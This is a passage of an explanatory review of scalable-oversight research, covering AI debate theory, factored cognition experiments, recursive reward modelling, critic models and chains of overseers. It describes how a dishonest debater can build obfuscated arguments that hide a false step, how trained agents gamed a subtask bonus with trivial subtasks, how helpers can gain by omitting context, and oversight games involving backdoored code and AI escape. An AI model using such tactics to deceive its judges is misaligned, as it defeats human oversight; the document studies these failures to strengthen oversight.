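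These theorems answer part of the objection about best play, because a real machine could carry out the honest strategy, but they cover a narrower range of problems. A person with enough time must be able to verify the solution by reading all the reasoning behind it, which excludes answers that have no such explanation. The debaters must predict human judgements very accurately, and the theorems allow for random disagreement among people but not for shared mistakes. Training might also fail to find the honest strategy even though a limited model could carry it out. Outside this range of problems, limited debaters still face obfuscated arguments.

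### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's effort by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits the judge must read from the question and the debate to be sure of deciding correctly. Suppose a circuit of $s$ logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and then that gate's output and two inputs. The total is $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

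If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, the judge needs at least $\log_2 n$ bits. The main theorem is that some multiple of $\log n$ is enough for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. For a million-bit question, the paper gives a figure of around 20 bits however hard the problem is, but 20 is strictly the minimum. If the original judge's check needs a circuit of $n^2$ gates, the same method takes about 43 bits. Both numbers are tiny compared with a million, but the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether limited debaters could do as well.

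*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) studies limited debaters and finds that the work required depends on how fragile the argument is. Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. If she claims 66 such papers and there is no majority, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so a paper Bob picks at random has a better than one in four chance of being wrong. If she claims only 50, a single wrong paper would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check them all to find it. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile.

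The measure of fragility, $\rho$, is 4 for the 66 papers. If Alice's argument has $d$ levels of claims and no claim has a fragility above $\rho$, Bob has at least a $\rho^{-d}$ chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom. With $\rho=4$ and five levels, this is about one in 1,000, and Bob can try repeatedly. At the same depth, a full tree with 99 claims under each claim would have about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues prove that the number of queries must grow at least as fast as $\rho^d$ in any protocol that can ask for human judgements but has no information about how people reach them. They also prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does, whereas the earlier prover-estimator debate guaranteed correct answers only on average.

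### Guarantees without an opponent

Neither recursive reward modelling nor market-making appears to have a comparable theorem that limits both the honest model's work and the judge's. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that most guarantees for nested oversight, in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones in stages, have been qualitative. Recursive reward modelling is one such scheme, and it is hard to analyse because researchers don't know exactly what even one round of reward modelling converges to, as Hubinger acknowledges in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*.

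Market-making is hard to analyse for a different reason. The trader is supposed to ignore later rounds, but its arguments change what it will face in them. As the coin-flip commenter pointed out, this means the training doesn't fit the standard definition of a two-player game. Gho and colleagues argue that market-making rewards truthful contributions, but their argument is about incentives and doesn't show how many rounds a forecast takes to settle or how much computing power the trader needs.

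A judge may not always need an opposing model to check an answer efficiently. In *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), a single model has to convince the judge. Theorists have known since the early 1990s that one model can do this for any problem in PSPACE, but the proof requires an exact description of the computation and fails when some steps depend on human judgement. Chen and colleagues found protocols that work if the result would survive changes to a small fraction, $\varepsilon$, of the human answers. In one of them, the number of answers the judge must check grows with $1/\varepsilon$, if the model has limited computing power. A helper in RRM might use a similar method to prove that its report is correct, but the theorems don't cover reward models or the errors that build up when one helper trains on another's reports.

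## Breaking questions into parts the judge can check

The theorems about limited judges start with questions that are already divided into parts the judge can check, such as a sum or the steps of a program. Most real questions have to be divided first. Factored cognition means solving a hard intellectual task by dividing it repeatedly until each part makes sense without the rest. Debate and recursive reward modelling rely on this directly, and market-making relies on it when the trader settles a large question by citing the market-maker's answers to smaller ones.

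### Work that people already divide

The optimistic case is that most skilled work is already divided among people who see only part of it. The LessWrong post *solving math problems by relay* gives the example of an electric car, where separate groups build the engine and the battery, design the steering and test the car for safety. Each group divides its job further, among people who may know little about how their part fits into the whole. One reader of the post pointed out that short pieces of work also make good training data, because developers can record far more examples of ten-minute tasks than of ten-year ones.

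However, members of a real team know what they are building. A battery engineer knows the battery is for a car and can ask about its weight. The theory requires self-contained pieces, so that someone could solve part of a physics problem without knowing it had anything to do with physics.

The post describes an experiment from late 2018 that tested this with programmers. Each worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant sometimes received a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases needed all ten minutes to read it. The same participant made the most progress when someone had already separated out a small task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. One of the organisers thought the experiment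 showed little about factored cognition, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the difficulty.

### Judging a film review one step at a time

Ought (2020) split the evaluation of an argument into steps, which is closer to what RRM and debate require. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, for example that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged every step, and a claim passed only if all its steps passed.

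When judges saw only the claim, they guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, which is no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the most favourable settings accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. Judges disagreed so much about individual steps that the outcome depended heavily on how the researchers combined their estimates:

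| Estimate used for each step | Estimate needed to pass | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (close to the lowest) | 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Rejecting every claim would have given the correct verdict 51% of the time.

Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Other remarks in the review made their age clear, but no short quotation contained enough of them to correct the impression.

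In another case, the subclaims established that a film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread despite a ban in China. Judges accepted the conclusion that the reviewer was glad the film's political message had spread, but the reviewer was actually excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and so could not point out that the argument was missing a link. Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted and found that they had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them.

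Some of this was due to the rules of the experiment. Ought proposed to let the second expert explain objections, to make each step simpler and to use larger trees, but had not yet tried these changes. The harder problem is that a passage can convey something that none of its sentences conveys alone. In Ought's example, a film review describes a character's misfortunes at length, which makes the paragraph favourable as a whole, although no single sentence says much about the film's quality.

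### Summaries of summaries

A book is easier to divide because it already comes in sections. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI project to summarise novels section by section. Raters who had not read the whole book could still evaluate the model's work quickly. The model produced sensible summaries of entire novels, but they matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5% of books. Another model used the summaries to answer questions in NarrativeQA, a test about books and film scripts, and achieved competitive results, so the summaries must have kept much of the plot.

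The method makes some errors hard to correct. The model works from only the summaries one level down when it writes the final summary, so it can't restore a detail it left out of an early chapter's summary, even if that detail becomes important near the end. If it confused two characters in one section, the mistake can pass into every summary above. A rater who compares the final summary with the summaries beneath it will find that they agree.

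### Models that learn to divide tasks

In these experiments, people or a fixed procedure decided how to divide the work. More recently, researchers have trained models to decide for themselves. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) let a model launch copies of itself on subtasks, and those copies could launch more. After training on medium-difficulty tasks in a crafting game inspired by Minecraft, the model succeeded 88% of the time on hard tasks, compared with 20% for a model trained to work alone. On 50 research questions that required many web searches, the success rates were 40% and 24%, but dividing the work took about 18 times as long on questions that both models answered correctly.

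These tasks had final answers that a program or an answer key could check, and the results show that models can learn useful ways to divide such tasks. Rewarding the division itself is harder. Gandhi and colleagues' reward for each copy was

$$R = s + \lambda \bar{s}$$

where $s$ measures success on the copy's own task, $\bar{s}$ is the average success of the subtasks it created, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. When they tried a bonus for the number of successful subtasks instead, the model launched many easy, unnecessary ones, and its performance on the real tasks eventually collapsed. With $\lambda = 0.4$, ten trivial subtasks would earn a bonus of 4, while solving the actual task earned 1. Using the average limits the bonus to 0.4, but a single trivial subtask is still enough to earn all of it.

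Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* that solving the subtasks doesn't show that they were the right subtasks to create. Their system rewards a decision to delegate only if the whole task succeeds. The size of the reward depends on what share of the undivided subtasks (the leaves of the task tree) came from that decision. In a successful tree with eight leaves, a decision that led to six of them would earn 0.75.

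Adding this reward raised the success rate from 60% to 65% on a set of text games with tasks that depend on each other, and from 5% to 23% on the hardest games. It made almost no difference in the crafting game. Training the model to write grading criteria for its subtasks had a larger effect on the text games, about nine percentage points. Lyu and colleagues tested only one small model, with four billion parameters, on two artificial benchmarks.

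This reward requires a reliable verdict on the whole task, which an overseer lacks in scalable oversight. If a bad answer can persuade the judge, the reward will reinforce whatever way of dividing the question made that answer persuasive.

### An error that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can divide a question so that nobody can find the false part. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem. It came up in OpenAI's human debates about physics, after Barnes and colleagues introduced rules against evasion and ambiguity. Both debaters knew the answer was wrong, but neither could tell which step of a long argument contained the mistake.

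Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments:

1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
2. Claim that the subclaim is true and that it supports your answer.
3. Defend these claims in the same way, and keep going.

A version in formal logic shows why this works. Let $F$ be a false statement. The debater picks any statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "$A$" and "$A$ implies $F$". Exactly one of these is false: the second if $A$ is true, and the first if it isn't. The debater can then split each claim in two. To defend $A$, for example, the debater picks a new statement $B$ and claims "$B$ implies $A$" and "if $B$ implies $A$, then $A$". After $k$ rounds there are $2^k$ claims, and still only one is false. After ten rounds, an opponent who picks one of the 1,024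 claims at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the error.

Prime numbers provide a more concrete example. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A fast test can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. Each further split halves the range, so a debater who always knew which half contained a factor could find it in about 2,000 steps. But no known method can factor such numbers efficiently, and much encryption depends on this for its security.

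Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof behind the fast test is much easier than factoring, so a failure to find an error in that proof is good evidence that it is sound. Honest and obfuscated physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Two honest arguments had already reached about 30 steps each with less than half of their structure written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. A dishonest debater could claim that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as an honest debater would claim about an obfuscated one. Any single step the judge checked would be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

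They concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw, or if it would take many flaws to overturn it. They think many important decisions have no argument of either kind. An expert may be right to trust an intuition built on hundreds of similar cases, but may not be able to break it into steps a layperson can check.

It is unclear how often the problem would arise between trained models. In comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes said her honest debaters might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Irving said later experiments had been too weak to show whether the problem was present.

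### Betting on probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the error. The two models are called the prover and the estimator.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is "yes". The prover's first payment is larger on average when this probability favours its answer.
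2. The prover says whether the latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A fixed rule calculates what these probabilities imply for the larger claim. If the result differs from the earlier estimate in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses by the same rule.
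5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two models repeat steps 2 to 4 on it for higher stakes.
6. At the lowest level, a human judges the remaining claim, and this judgement replaces the calculated result.

Apart from the first payment, the prover's expected gain in each round is

$$w\,a\,(v-p)$$

Here $p$ is the earlier estimate, $v$ is the value implied by the new estimates or the human judgement, and $w$ is the stake. The prover's prediction, $a$, is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

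Suppose a program is safe to release only if all ten of its modules work, and one has a fault that neither model can locate. In ordinary debate, the critic has to name the faulty module and will be wrong nine times out of ten. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can say that exactly one module is faulty and give each a 90% chance of working, which implies that the program is unsafe. If the prover bets that the estimate for some module is too low, it gains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9 with probability 0.1, so its average gain is zero. The hidden fault no longer helps the prover, because the prover can't locate it either.

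The estimator can't win by giving every claim a low probability. If it gives true claims low probabilities, it must either contradict itself at some level or disagree with the human judge at the end. The stakes rise during the debate so that an honest prover gains more from that contradiction or disagreement than it could have lost earlier.

For arguments in general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some estimator can give probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth, without using vastly more computing power than the prover. Their bound on the estimator's work grows with $q\,2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each level. Going from two subclaims to ten would multiply the bound by about 84 million, so each claim must be split into only a few subclaims. The proof constructs the estimator by a method too slow to run, so it doesn't show that training would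 find such an estimator.

Another assumption is that the prover and the estimator have much the same knowledge. In the comments on the 2025 post, Irving said that a stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against. He suggested using similar models and giving the estimator access to the prover's reasoning or context.

### Arguments that survive small errors

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, a condition that has an exact definition. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, however the errors are related. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\epsilon$,

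$$P(\text{conclusion wrong}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

A two-thirds majority, like the 66 supporting papers out of 99, has $\rho = 4$. An argument that needs all ten of its steps to be true has $\rho = 10$. If each of the ten steps is wrong 10% of the time and no two are ever wrong at once, the conclusion is always wrong.

With $d$ levels of division, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows with $\rho^d$. A 1,000-step proof repeatedly divided in half has $\rho = 2$ and about ten levels, which comes to about 1,000 debates, so debate requires no fewer checks than going through every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on less exact evidence.

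A prover whose only arguments are unstable will lose on average, even if its answer is right. The protocol therefore rejects some sound arguments along with obfuscated ones. Barnes objected that this doesn't solve the examples in her original post, which were about distinguishing long, fragile honest arguments from dishonest ones. In reply to another reader, she said that stability seemed to rule out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She was discussing an earlier, stricter definition. The current one allows such arguments, but they take a lot of computation.

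Brown-Cohen and Irving say they don't know whether most questions have stable arguments. They prove that a stable argument always exists when there is enough independent evidence, but the judge must be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. For example, three studies that agree may all have used the same faulty data. UK AISI also expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point. If a debater misinterprets the question at the start, for instance, the evidence for the resulting answer may be useless, however much there is.

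### Hidden errors in recursive reward modelling and market-making

In recursive reward modelling, no model is rewarded for disputing how the evaluation was divided. For the program with ten modules, a separate helper might inspect each module. Nine would correctly report finding no fault, and the tenth would miss the fault and report the same. The judge would see ten favourable reports and give the program a high rating. Barnes described a similar problem for iterated amplification: if a division includes questions the model can't answer, nobody can reliably tell it from a good division without going through the whole tree.

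Helpers could reduce this risk by reporting how likely they were to have missed something. If each of the ten modules had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 35%, and the judge would know not to trust the program. Developers would have to reward helpers for accurate probabilities as well as for finding faults. An advantage of RRM over debate is that the evaluators choose how to divide the assessment, so a dishonest policy can't choose a division that hides its mistake. It may still learn to exploit gaps in the list of checks.

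In market-making, the trader has a reason to look for the faulty module, but earns a reward only if pointing it out changes the forecast. Once the market-maker predicts the judge well, the trader has to convince the judge. Saying that one of the ten modules must be faulty, without saying which, may not be enough. If the judge always accepted this objection, the trader could use it just as well against a program with no faults.

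The market-maker's forecast resembles the estimator's probabilities, but the market-maker is rewarded for matching the judge's final opinion, while the estimator has to withstand bets on individual parts, which a human may check. If neither the trader nor the judge can find the faulty module and the judge would therefore approve the program, the market-maker gets the most reward by predicting approval.

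## Whether checking is easier than doing, and how far helpers can be stacked

Recursive reward modelling assumes that evaluating a piece of work is easier than producing it, and that evaluating a helper's report is easier still. Whether this holds depends on the kind of check available. A computer can check some work completely, and an expert can check other work with effort, but some work has no reliable check.

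### Proofs that a computer can check

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several important open problems in mathematics that AI agents have solved. One is the "dying percolation conjecture", which says that a random network built on a grid has no infinite connected cluster at the density above which such clusters appear. The paper cites a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

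With a checker like this, checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Finding a proof can take years of work and new ideas, but the computer checks it mechanically. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the conjecture, but they only need to read its statement and the definitions it relies on. Such a checker also gives a good training signal, because a proof with a fabricated step fails and earns no reward.

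Most mechanical checks cover less. The translation of Bun passed its tests and still broke some things, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Many tasks, such as choosing between two transit designs, have no exact definition of success that a computer could check.

### Answers that experts can check with effort

To test AI agents on calculations, Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. They turned the answers into numbers or sequences that a model could not easily guess, so marking seemed to require only a comparison with the specialist's answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but after consulting the specialists they found subtle errors in the original solutions. The model's answer matched the corrected solution each time.

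Checking such a calculation can mean redoing it if there is no trustworthy answer to compare it with. For one problem about black holes, a physicist needed about a day to adapt a calculation from a paper he had co-written. Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days. The model's conflicting answers did make the check easier, since they showed the specialists which of their own solutions to re-examine.

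In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. They asked physicists to review answers that the graders of existing tests had marked wrong. On three tests drawn from published exercises, the grader, the question or the reference solution was at fault in 148 of 152 cases. One automatic grader gave no credit for the answer $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference solution was $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same quantity. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from a published 32.3% to 87.5% after the physicists wrote their own solutions and repaired or removed flawed questions, although the new score covers only 54 of the 70 original problems.

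On those three tests, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, so the audit can't show how often graders accept wrong answers. That error matters more in training because, as Elasky and colleagues point out, it teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward.

### Research that reviewers disagree about

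Open-ended research is harder to check than a calculation because there is no single right answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage to write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers, and the scores were 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One researcher objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

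These graders had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer review is much less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly one paper in four, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected around half of the papers accepted in the first. A policy trained on such verdicts would get a very noisy reward, and a reviewer with only a few hours might not find out whether a result is correct.

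The agents also had access to AI reviewers. One, a helper that saw only the finished paper and a review form, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but it listed the most serious ones among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this recommendation in their final reports.

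Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that current models may be better at judging research than at doing it. They also note a weakness in this evidence. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Sometimes breaking up the evaluation doesn't make it easier. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of asking how to solve climate change. Judging the answer may require resolving complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. A helper assigned to one of these questions would have a task as hard as the original.

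### Helpers that look for faults

Early experiments with critics tested whether models could take over finding faults, which is a different task from confirming them. In an OpenAI project by Saunders and colleagues, a model's criticisms of summaries helped people find about 50% more flaws. People might have been accepting spurious criticisms, so the researchers also had writers hide a flaw in some summaries. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers considered 71% of the criticisms people made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

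The researchers also tested whether the model pointed out every flaw it could detect. They took two of its summaries and chose one in two different ways:

1. The model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, and they kept the one with the lower estimate.
2. The model wrote a criticism of each summary, people rated how serious and valid the criticisms were, and they kept the summary with the less serious one.

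Selecting summaries by the model's own estimates of their quality gave better results than selecting them by its criticisms, and the difference did not shrink in larger models. The model apparently had information about quality that its criticisms left out. This doesn't show that it was deliberately hiding flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might have recognised a style of writing that tends to go with poor summaries, without identifying any particular flaw. The criticisms did better than the estimates on addition problems and reading tests.

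CriticGPT, the code critic that McAleese and colleagues described in 2024, was tested on a harder task. Experienced contractors hid bugs in programs and recorded each one. They were also asked to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Raters who didn't know who had written each criticism preferred the model's to a paid human reviewer's in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% on code with hidden bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless.

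The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer criticisms caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. Contractors who could edit the critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. This is good evidence for the arrangement RRM needs, in which the helper searches and a person decides which of its findings are real.

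However, raters agreed more about which criticism was better when they had a description of the actual bug. McAleese and colleagues warned that without this description, people may struggle to check an obscure claim or notice an important omission. In real oversight nobody can supply it, so confirming a fault may be harder than the experiment suggests.

OpenAI has since used a critic on a much larger scale. Trębacz reports in her talk on the company's automated code reviewer that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. *Deploying agentic code review at scale with GPT-5-Codex*, a summary by the software vendor ZenML, reports that programmers inside OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. A programmer who knows the code can usually check a specific complaint quickly, so these figures support the idea that confirming a fault is easier than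 finding it. The reviewer did significantly better when it could read the whole repository than when it saw only the changed lines, so a helper with a narrow task may still need a lot of context.

### Criticising the critics

If a person can't judge a piece of work but can judge a criticism of it, perhaps someone can also judge a criticism that is itself too hard to assess directly. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this idea on multiple-choice questions:

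1. Two people answer the question and show their reasoning.
2. Two critics each read both answers, explain what is right or wrong with them and choose an answer of their own.
3. Another person reads the answers and the criticisms, then chooses again. This is a critique of the critiques.
4. The process can continue, with each new level reading two assessments from the level below, along with the earlier material.

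Wen and colleagues recruited 32 graduates and used five tests with 64 questions each. Accuracy should rise somewhat just because several people have worked on a question. A critique of critiques takes five people's work, so they also measured how accurate a majority vote would be with about the same total effort, using either answers or first-level critiques. The last column gives the better of these two votes.

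| Percentage correct | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote for similar effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rises at every level, but most of the advantage disappears in comparison with voting. Each question counts for about 1.6 percentage points, so mathematics is the only test on which the critique of critiques beat the best vote by more than one question. The researchers also tried a third level of critique, which reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, two to four points above the best vote for similar effort.

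Wen and colleagues then had people assess answers and critiques written by two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. They chose harder questions, on which the models did better than the people:

| Percentage correct | Person alone | Model alone | Person's critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B model | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
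| Mathematics, 72B model | 43.8 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B model | 34.4 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B model | 34.4 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

At the first level, people were more accurate than they had been alone and more accurate than the model's original answers. This is the most encouraging result for scalable oversight, because the people were weaker than the models they were judging. Adding levels helped less reliably, and accuracy fell from the second level to the third in three of the four rows. Nobody in these experiments was trying to mislead the critics.

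Models did worse at critiquing critiques. Across all questions, their critiques rarely improved on their first answers. On questions that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model often got wrong, accuracy in mathematics rose only from 31.7% to 35.9% over three levels of critique. When both answers it read were wrong, its critique was right 1.1% of the time, so a mistake they shared almost always passed to the next level. The model is far weaker than current ones, so the numbers are out of date, but any stack of helpers would have to deal with the same kind of failure.

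Tests with newer models have not yet shown that extra rounds help either. Elasky and colleagues tested debates about programs and logic puzzles in which the two sides could reply to each other. Removing the replies did not measurably change the judge's accuracy, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

### A chain of overseers

Helpers can also be stacked by ability. In nested oversight, each model that has been successfully overseen then oversees a slightly stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* describes a way to estimate how often such a chain would work.

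The researchers set up games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, one that is 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins 9%. The researchers then compared skill at each game with general ability, taken from a public ranking based on people's votes. In their model, skill stays flat until a system has enough general ability to play at all, then rises in a straight line and eventually levels off.

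Every step in a chain has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. The calculation is simplest when skill in both roles rises by one point for every point of general ability. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and $n$ the number of equal steps. Let $L$ be the overseer's lead in the game when both sides have the same general ability. The paper's formula can then be written as

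$$P = \left(1+10^{(\Delta/n-L)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

The lead $L$ puts a number on how much easier checking is than getting past the check. Take a gap of 800 points and compare a game that gives the overseer a lead of 600 with one that gives it no lead:

| Number of steps | Lead of 600 points | No lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 65% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 46% | Less than 0.001% |

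With four steps, each model is 200 points more able than its overseer. If the game favours the overseer by 600 points, the overseer has a net advantage of 400 and wins about 91% of the time. The probability of winning all four steps is 68%, compared with 24% for one large step. With more than four steps, each win is only slightly more likely, and the extra chances of failure outweigh the gain.

When checking has no advantage over doing, the overseer is behind at every step, however small the step is. With four steps, it wins each one only 24% of the time, so the chain is even less likely to succeed than a single attempt, which is itself very unlikely to succeed. Adding overseers therefore doesn't make up for the missing advantage.

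The paper applies this method to four games. The success rates below are for a gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
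| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's large apparent lead over the other games is hard to interpret, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. More usefully, on most of the question sets, more capable judges did better in debate, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because more capable attackers wrote working backdoors more often. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

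These rates are rough estimates. The researchers tested single steps with models available in early 2025, then calculated success rates for chains from lines fitted to the results. They prompted models to be deceptive, whereas a model trained to deceive might do it better. The calculation also treats the steps as independent. In a real chain, an overseer with an undetected fault might pass it on to the next model or ignore it there. Repeated use adds risk, since a chain that succeeds 68% of the time has only about a 46% chance of succeeding twice in a row.

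RRM would not necessarily fail at these rates, because its helpers don't have to oversee a model almost as able as themselves. Each can do a narrower task, such as looking for missing data, which might give it a larger advantage over the model it checks. But the calculation shows that supporters of RRM would have to measure how much easier it is to do each evaluation task than to hide a fault from the helper doing it, as well as how often the helpers are right on ordinary work.

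### Recognising a good objection

The judge only has to compare two positions in debate or revise an opinion in market-making, but must still recognise a real fault when another model points it out. Saunders and colleagues warn that a judge may be unable to tell a misleading criticism of a good answer from a sound criticism of a poor one.

The outcome of a debate over the disputed physics answers could depend on whether the judge knows physics. Suppose one debater defends the specialist's solution, and the other defends GPT-6 Astra's and points to the line where the specialist made a mistake. A physicist could check that line without redoing the calculation. A judge who knew no physics might trust the specialist, and the debater who was right would lose.

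Market-making has the same weakness. If the judge would trust the specialist anyway, the market-maker would learn to predict that, and the trader would gain nothing by pointing out the mistake.

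## Whether the rewards favour honest answers

Even a judge that would recognise a good objection needs a helper to raise it, and a helper trained by reinforcement learning will learn to do that only if it is rewarded. The incentives are easiest to see if we assume that the judge draws the right conclusions from whatever it sees and each helper cares only about its own reward.

### A claim without its context

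Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that even this ideal judge can reward a misleading report. In their example, the judge initially estimates the probability of some event at 0.1. The helper knows of a claim that would raise the estimate to 0.4, and of some context that would then lower it to 0.2. For instance, the event might be that a new program crashes in its first week, the claim that it crashed last night during testing, and the context that the test machine was short of memory.

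Suppose the judge's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If a report moves the estimate from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the judge who has just read it will value it at

$$p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

The claim alone is worth about 0.31 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the claim with its context about 0.04. A helper rewarded immediately with this value therefore earns about seven times as much by leaving out the context. The paper compares shorter expressions, $\ln(0.4/0.1)$ and $\ln(0.2/0.1)$, which are about 1.39 and 0.69. These are the gains if the event happens rather than the expected gains, but they also favour leaving out the context.

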